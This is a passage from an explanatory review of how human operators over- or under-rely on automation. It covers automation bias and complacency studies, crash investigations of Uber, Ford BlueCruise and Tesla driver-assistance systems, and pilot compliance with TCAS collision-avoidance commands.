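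Liability can also make an operator reject advice that her employer would want her to follow, because she weighs the consequences for herself. Suppose a missed fault costs the grid company 100 times as much as a needless shutdown, so that she should act on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being real. If managers reprimand her for every needless shutdown but blame the software's maker for most missed faults, a missed fault may be only 20 times as bad for her as a needless shutdown. It then makes sense for her to act only on alarms with more than about a 5% chance of being real, so she will ignore those that are 1.9% likely to be real. Rules can also discourage operators from rejecting advice. A pilot who must obey a collision-avoidance command takes a personal risk by overriding it, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong. Students in laboratory experiments stand to lose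 only a few dollars and face neither pressure, so these experiments may misjudge how often working operators reject correct advice.

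## Why do operators accept wrong outputs and stop checking?

An operator who knows that a system is usually right has good reason to follow it and to attend to other things while it runs. Both habits serve her well until the system fails. Automation bias is using the system's output in place of one's own weighing of the evidence. For example, software in a grid control room might recommend disconnecting a healthy line, and the operator might do so even though the readings next to the recommendation are normal. Complacency is checking the system less often than its record and the stakes call for. An operator would be complacent if the software stopped updating one substation and she didn't look at that part of the display for three hours, when she had reason to check it every half hour.

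Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, and an error of omission when she misses an event because the system did not flag it. Omission errors overlap with complacency, since an operator who waits for an alarm has often stopped checking the readings herself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. An operator who never looks at the readings needs a reason to look, while one who looks but follows the software anyway needs help weighing what she sees.

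### Errors in simulated flights

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected was constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

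After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. On average, they caught about 33% of failures, compared with 82% for the other group. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. They could evidently recognise a failure, but missed many when they also had to attend to two other tasks.

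*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with students in a simulated flight. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

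In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 professional pilots missed more than half of the automation failures that affected the flight path or settings. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though the other engine indications were normal. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there, so operators' own accounts of why they followed an output may be unreliable.

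Shutting down the engine may have been a reasonable decision, since an engine fire is much worse than a needless shutdown. But the pilots showed automation bias by not making proper use of the other evidence in front of them, which they could have checked at a glance.

### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. A busy operator shifts her attention from a process that seems to run without her to a task that will suffer immediately if she neglects it. She neglects the process itself in complacency, and the evidence that could contradict the automated advice in automation bias. She may look at that evidence without taking it in, so a recording of her gaze would wrongly suggest that she had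 checked it.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also occurs in teams, so a second grid operator offers less protection than one might expect, especially if each operator assumes the other is checking the software.

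Attention may not explain every case. In a 2017 review that Romeo and Conti summarise, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people who had only one task, and attributed it to mental load, especially the difficulty of verifying an output. This finding may differ from the 1993 result because participants in that experiment could check the automation by looking at a display. Recalculating the power flows to check a recommendation can overload a grid operator who has no other task.

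Operators' beliefs about the system also matter. In another experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced omission errors to lapses of vigilance. They traced commission errors partly to a failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement. Extra time to check would help with the lapses, but might do little to help an operator who sees a conflicting reading and assumes the reading is wrong.

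### Why reliable systems get less checking

A more reliable system deserves fewer checks, and this makes its remaining failures harder to catch. A simple model shows how. Suppose an operator checks a process every T hours, and each check costs c because it takes her away from other work. Silent faults begin at random, at a rate of λ per hour, and continue until she checks. Each hour that a fault goes unnoticed costs d. On average a fault begins halfway between two checks, so it lasts T ÷ 2 hours:

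Cost per hour = c ÷ T + λ × d × T ÷ 2

The cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

Best interval = √(2c ÷ (λ × d))

The table uses a cost of 1 for each check and 50 for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed.

| | One fault per 100 hours | One fault per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Average time a fault goes unnoticed | 1 hour | 10 hours |
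| Average damage per fault | 50 | 500 |
| Total cost per hour | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Share of checks that find a fault | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

Making the system a hundred times more reliable cuts the total loss to a tenth, but each fault then does ten times as much damage because the operator sensibly checks less often. An investigator who looks only at the faults would see much worse monitoring.

In practice she may wait even longer between checks than the model's best interval. At that interval, 499 of every 500 checks find nothing, and people tend to give up a habit that is so rarely rewarded. She also has little evidence for estimating the failure rate, since 10,000 hours is about five years of full-time work. After three years without a fault, she can't tell from her own experience whether the software fails once in five years or once in fifty.

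The model leaves out what happens to the operator between checks. If she checks less often, she knows less about the state of the process and may need longer to work out what has gone wrong. Her skill may also fade if the system does the work for her, and there are signs of this among endoscopists who routinely use AI. Both effects make a fault more harmful even when she eventually notices it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), objected to calling operators complacent just because they miss failures. An operator monitoring several processes cannot watch them all continuously, so even the best schedule will miss some events. They argued that researchers should first work out how often she ought to look, and call her complacent only if she looks less often. In the example above, if a rare fault clears itself after an hour, an operator who checks every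 20 hours will miss it 95% of the time without being complacent.

This objection applies to the 1993 experiment, whose main evidence was how many failures people detected, not how often they looked. Participants with variable automation monitored better, so better monitoring was possible. Whether it was worth the effort depends on how much looking more often would have worsened performance in tracking and fuel management.

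Moray and Inagaki's standard is hard to apply outside the laboratory, because someone has to estimate the failure rate, the damage and the value of the operator's other work. An employer and an operator may disagree about all of these. Still, an investigator can learn little about whether an operator was negligent from a missed fault alone, and also needs to know how often she checked the system, how it had performed until then, and what else she had to do.

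### Does more automation make failures worse?

Human-factors researchers call one version of this problem the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall. The more work a system takes over, the better things go while it functions and the worse they go when it stops. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, who compared conditions within each of 18 experiments by degree of automation. This degree rises when a system takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or does more within a stage.

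For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −.34 |
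| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 |

The gain in routine work is the clearest result. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The average effect on workload fell short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with more automation.

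Performance after a breakdown seemed to worsen most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that operators who choose their own actions have to keep track of the situation, which helps when they must take over. For example, a grid operator who receives a diagnosis must still work out which lines can carry more power, but one who receives a complete remedy does not have to.

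The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance by hand after a breakdown. Their results were −.82 and −1, and both came from a Berlin research group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The method also converts statistical significance into ranks. If an experiment has only two conditions, any significant difference counts as 1 or −1, however small, and any other result counts as 0. The averages therefore reflect how consistently experiments found a difference, not how much worse operators became.

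Critics also doubt that the results apply to trained operators. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation was associated with better routine performance in one of those four, worse performance in another and no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, which tested working air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

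Jamieson and Skraaning added results from licensed nuclear operators who handled complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a plant's control room. The researchers compared four levels of automation for the operators' procedures. Routine performance and workload did not change with the level of automation, and awareness of the situation improved with more automation, although it had been predicted to decline. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) places such work in a series of simulator studies that began in 1997.

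The two researchers then published a formal test of the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed that the test was adequate in their response, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A test of the trade-off needs to measure how operators perform once the automation fails, and the earlier table of nuclear results had no figure for that. Those results count against the claim that more automation always reduces awareness, but they don't show whether the operators would have struggled if they had suddenly had to carry out the procedures by hand.

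"More automation" can also be hard to define. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had tried to rank cockpit automation in levels. Several gave up because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale. An engineer can still ask whether a function leaves the operator with a decision to make, and that distinction is the more useful part of the 2014 finding.

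### Experience, time pressure and accountability

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with scores from an AI. Accuracy was about 80% at every level of experience when the scores were right, but when they were wrong it fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the most experienced. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely to accept a risk category that was too high, but errors of omission were similar in all three groups. Experience may help people recognise a wrong claim more than it helps them notice what the system has left out.

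Knowing a little about AI may not help people judge its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with advice from an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to appropriate reliance. Romeo and Conti attribute the middle group's errors to overconfidence. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it can't show that teaching someone more about AI would change how she relies on it.

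People tend to rely more on an output when they are short of time, perhaps because checking takes effort. Cao and colleagues (2023) limited how long 40 people could study a problem before seeing an AI's suggestion, and how long they had to decide afterwards. People with less time to decide stayed closer to the suggestion, while those who had studied the problem for longer trusted their own judgement more. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted suggestions better in spatial reasoning even when they had to hurry. A grid operator may benefit more from a few minutes spent understanding the network before a fault than from the same time spent reading a recommendation during one.

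High stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2020), 40 people worked with an alerting system that was 70% reliable. Those in a high-risk condition trusted it more, particularly under a heavy workload. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, but that is a broad conclusion from so little evidence. Simulated danger also differs from the real danger of a decision that could black out a city.

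The evidence on accountability is more divided. In the 1998 cockpit study, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may already have been more careful. In the 2000 study, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a study of 93 people, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that telling participants an AI could make errors led them to check its assessments of job candidates more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility did not.

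Romeo and Conti say that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. That may be too strong, given the 2000 study, which falls outside their review period. Accountability seems more likely to help when operators have time to check and are held accountable for something that checking can improve, because a warning that they will be blamed doesn't give them more time or better information.

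### Automation bias or agreement?

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues (2023) gave 124 police officers recommendations that agreed or disagreed with their professional judgement, and the officers tended to follow those that agreed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people deciding whether to dismiss teachers selectively followed advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) reported a similar preference for agreeable advice in mental-health diagnosis. All three teams attribute their findings to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

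The two explanations are easy to confuse because the most common measure in the review, agreement with wrong recommendations, doesn't show what people would have decided alone. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias doesn't explain why people follow advice despite their reservations. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet relied on it anyway. Confirmation bias also explains little when an operator misses a fault because no alarm sounded, since she may have had no opinion to confirm. Such misses matter more in a control room than in most of the review's experiments, where people judged one case at a time and the case didn't change.

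### Who takes the blame?

When an operator accepts a wrong output, people may blame her for an error that the system's design made likely. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the accident had little control over what happened but takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

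One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether it had closed. The operators made mistakes, including cutting back the emergency cooling water, but they were working with misleading instruments and many alarms sounding at once. Elish makes a similar argument about people who supervise automated cars, including the test driver in a fatal crash.

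Her argument rests on a few well-documented accidents, so it can't show how often the wrong party is blamed. It also doesn't excuse every operator, since someone who ignores a clear instruction to check has some control over the outcome. But a company may describe an operator as the final safeguard while giving them ten systems to watch and four seconds to intervene. If the operator then fails to stop an accident, disciplining them leaves the next operator with the same workload and time limit.

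## When do drivers trust partly automated vehicles too much or too little?

SAE International, which writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in without waiting for a warning. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3, conditional automation, drivers may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* names Mercedes' Drive Pilot as the only Level 3 system available to US consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 can drive with nobody at the wheel.

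The same behaviour can therefore be over-reliance in one car and correct use in another. A driver who reads her messages for 20 seconds is misusing a Level 2 system but may be using a Level 3 system as its designers intended. BlueCruise makes this distinction less clear, because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways but requires them to keep watching the road. In WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), engineering professor Missy Cummings warns that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably stop thinking about driving too.

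### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental system designed to drive fixed routes by itself. A safety driver had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which is much the same job as supervising a Level 2 car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed its last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

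| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What the system did | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Nothing | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification from lidar (laser scanning) alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Nothing | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Nothing | Looking down |
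| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Still in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Disengages because the driver has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |

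The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it often treated her as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, and the driver received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits, not just to make the collision less severe. Uber relied on the driver to handle the emergency, but its system did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

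Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo assumed ideal sensor performance in these simulations, so the real system might have performed worse.

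The driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Yet her work record showed little sign of carelessness. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier.

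About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She may have learned to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over, though one takeover isn't enough to show that. With three seconds' notice of the pedestrian, she might have had a chance to avoid the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car and rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. The investigators also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention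 in real time and changed the software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it.

### Ford's BlueCruise

In March 2026, NTSB (2026) completed its investigation of two fatal crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway at night. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the Ford driver was looking at the navigation system and had received two alerts to watch the road in the half-minute before impact. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E drove at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit and hit stationary cars, killing two people. The driver was drunk and had probably been using her phone. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

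The board concluded that over-reliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes. The San Antonio crash is the better evidence, because the Philadelphia driver was drunk and told police she might have passed out, so it is hard to know how much her trust in BlueCruise mattered. In San Antonio, another driver saw the Honda in time to change lanes, although she said its lights were off. Still, investigators inferred over-reliance from what the drivers did, since nobody had measured their trust.

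*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that Ford's driver monitoring let glances away from the road go unnoticed. A driver who repeatedly looks away without a warning may reasonably conclude that she is watching closely enough. Ford replied that the NTSB investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

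US regulators have investigated Tesla for longer. After a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to give inattentive drivers stronger warnings. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached down for his phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

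The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, has two larger investigations of FSD. The first concerns fog, sun glare and other conditions that obscure the cameras' view. NHTSA moved it to a more serious stage in March 2026, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). It covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly enough. Tesla says newer software would have prevented three of those crashes. NHTSA opened the second investigation in October 2025, after 58 reports of cars running red lights or breaking other traffic laws. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

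The investigation of poor visibility matters most for trust because a driver can adjust her trust to the weather only if she knows that fog affects the cameras more than her own eyes. If the car is supposed to warn her when the cameras are impaired, and usually does, she has reason to take the absence of a warning as a sign that they still work well enough.

Individual crashes are harder to interpret. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside her home. The driver told police that FSD was on, but Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was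 asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

Public records often can't show whether a driver trusted a system too much or too little. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which one of the systems was reported as engaged, but the federal filings they used contained redactions. Even a complete record that a system was on would not show that the driver trusted it too much, because she might have been watching the road and reacted too late.

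### Attention after the first few weeks

Crash investigations begin with failures, so they can't show how most drivers behave. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed 20 volunteers for a month in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo that could control its speed and stay centered in its lane, and the other ten drove a Range Rover that could control only its speed.

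At first, the Volvo drivers showed only slightly more signs of inattention with the automation on than when driving by hand. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample is very small, and the two groups drove different cars. But the volunteers knew cameras were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

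In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off themselves, on 290 occasions. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. Drivers looked most often down or towards the centre screen for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 60 metres.

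Less attention need not mean more crashes if the car makes up for it. Tesla says that it does. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's figures for a 12-month period:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand with its active safety features on | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises the ninefold difference between the first and last rows. Comparing the first two rows is fairer because both involve the same make of car, and that difference is only threefold. Even this may overstate the benefit of FSD, since drivers choose when to use it and may take over on difficult roads. The figures, which nobody has independently audited, also measure the car and its driver together. If the driver brakes in time to prevent a collision, the miles that FSD has already driven still count in its favour.

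Motorhead (2026), a commentator critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that miles per collision have recently fallen. Non-highway roads made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% eleven months earlier, so a decline could be the result of driving on harder roads. It would not show that FSD is less safe than human drivers, as the title claims, without a comparison on similar roads.

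Insurance data are less favourable to partial automation. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. They distinguished it from automatic emergency braking, which does reduce crashes. Partial automation may still prevent some crashes and cause others. The cars were from model years no later than 2019, so the result doesn't show how safe the newest systems are.

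An individual driver can hardly judge from experience how safe a partly automated vehicle is. Tesla reports one major collision per 6 million miles, a distance that would take a driver about 500 years at 12,000 miles a year. She can learn more from near misses and from having to intervene, but both become rarer as the software improves. In *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, a Tesla engineer calls version 15 "25x safer" than version 14 but says the difference is hard to notice on any single drive. By the same reasoning, a driver might not notice if an update made the car more dangerous.

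### Trust before and after a takeover

In a simulator, researchers can make the car fail at a chosen moment and ask about trust immediately before and after. Kraus and colleagues did this in 2019 with a simulated Level 3 car. In their first study, 31 people (average age 24) played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway. They rated their trust on a 7-point scale after each stage.

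Trust rose gradually while the car worked well. When the car reached a limit and issued a takeover request, average trust fell from about 5.5 to 5.3, then returned to 5.5 after more automated driving. In the group that experienced a malfunction, trust dropped further, from 5.7 to 5.1, but recovered just as quickly. By the end of the main drive, this group trusted the car about as much as the group that had no malfunction. A second takeover request lowered trust in both groups. The session ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether the drop would have lasted.

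This quick recovery could be reasonable or dangerous. When the simulated car malfunctioned, it signalled, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, so people learned that even its failures were safe. A driver who draws the same conclusion from a few harmless errors in a Level 2 car may be wrong, because that car might not detect its next error.

In the second study, with 47 people, Kraus and colleagues told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car later malfunctioned, their trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among unprepared participants fell from 5.60 to 5.13. The warning did not significantly lower initial trust, which should reassure manufacturers who worry that disclosing faults will put drivers off. However, the two groups had only 12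 and 11 people, and the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the practice malfunction.

Neither study tested whether people with more trust took over more slowly. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in *Introduction matters*, gave 40 people either a favourable or a sceptical introduction to a simulated automated car. The favourable group reported more trust, looked at the road less and took over later in a critical situation. Because the researchers varied the introduction, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation between trust and gaze. It also suggests that advertising could affect how quickly a driver reacts.

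### Drivers who switch systems off

Under-reliance is easier to observe in simpler driver aids, because a researcher can check whether they are on. For *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues inspected 983 vehicles brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake automatically were on in 93% of the vehicles that had them. Systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, or steer them back into it, were on in only 51%.

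Annoyance probably explains much of this gap. A lane warning can sound whenever a driver crosses a line without signalling, even if she is deliberately giving a cyclist more room. She may hear several on one journey, whereas forward collision warnings are usually rarer and concern a greater danger.

Drivers may leave an aid off for reasons other than distrust. For example, a driver may switch it off on a narrow country road, where it is little help, and forget to turn it back on. General attitude surveys reveal even less about use. Land Line cites a finding by the motoring organisation AAA that more than 60% of Americans are afraid of self-driving vehicles, but someone who would never ride in a driverless taxi may happily use lane keeping every day.

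European Union law requires emergency braking and emergency lane keeping in new cars to come back on every time the driver starts the car. This helps drivers who switch a system off for one journey and forget to switch it back on, but it may irritate drivers who find the system useless and must switch it off for every journey.

### Watching the driver

The EU also requires new cars to warn distracted drivers. The rule applied to new models from July 2024 and to all new cars from July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone in her lap. In Tempe, the driver's last glance down began about six seconds before impact. Such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, at roughly the same time as Volvo's collision warning.

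Warnings triggered by a single long glance are less effective against frequent short ones. In the almost three minutes before the Tempe crash, the driver looked down 23 times, but only seven glances lasted three seconds or longer. Most would not have triggered a warning, although together they took her attention off the road for much of that time.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. After the BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB called for federal performance standards for partial automation and for monitoring that detects distraction better. In 2024, IIHS rated the design of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitored drivers and how strongly they responded to inattention, but the ratings don't measure how many crashes the safeguards prevent. IIHS rated 11 systems poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable.

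Tesla has since made its driver monitoring less strict in the settings for faster driving, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The same version can also monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses. Fewer needless warnings could make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously. But drivers have less time to react at higher speeds, so Tesla's change needs evidence that the system doesn't also miss more distracted drivers.

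Product names are easier to change. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought would be safe to do while using five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Tesla has since renamed Full Self-Driving "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", after regulators and car experts complained that the old name was misleading. The survey suggests that a name can affect what people expect of a system before they have driven the car, but it can't show whether adding "Supervised" changes what drivers do after a month in which they have rarely had to intervene.

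## How do pilots, controllers, ships' officers and control-room staff respond to automated advice?

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few settings where researchers can see how working operators respond to automated commands, because radar stations record both the command and what the aircraft does next. On ships and in control rooms, more of the evidence comes from accidents, simulators and surveys.

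### How an aircraft tells its pilot to climb

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and altitude, and estimates how soon they will be closest. If another aircraft might come too near, the system first gives a traffic alert, which prepares the pilot and helps her look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft receive a command, their systems coordinate so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. Each system reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its command.

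A climb command normally requires the aircraft to rise at 1,500 feet per minute. The international standard assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of g. The pilot has no time to check the geometry herself. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to inform the controller of any deviation from the controller's instructions and to return to their assigned altitude once the system announces that the conflict is over.

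### How often pilots comply

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air-navigation organisation, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 first TCAS commands in more than nine million flight hours, roughly one for every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year might therefore receive one in a decade.

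Commands that lasted at least eight seconds were assessed in two ways. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The second method also accounts for the aircraft's vertical speed when the command came, and how much a pilot with normal reactions could have changed it in eight seconds.

| Command | Number | Followed, strict method | Opposite, strict method | Followed, second method | Opposite, second method |
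|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | under 1% |
| All | about 1,030 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

Most of the remaining pilots moved in the right direction but too weakly. Others did not respond measurably or overdid the manoeuvre.

The two methods differ most on opposite responses. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the system tells the pilot to level off. If she takes the standard five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the standard rate, she is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction, and levels off a little over a second later. The strict method can count this as flying the wrong way, even though she responded as the standard expects.

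Others have nevertheless repeated the strict figures. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, says that 34% of commands led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The second method is the fairer test of whether pilots obey, and it puts that figure at 1%. Even by that method, pilots did not respond fully correctly to almost half of commands.

Pilots report much better compliance than either method shows. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said that 15% of commands were not followed. Much of the difference may come from how compliance is defined. A pilot who climbs at 800 feet per minute instead of 1,500 probably thinks she complied. Under the second method, about 90% of responses were at least in the right direction, which is close to what the pilots reported.

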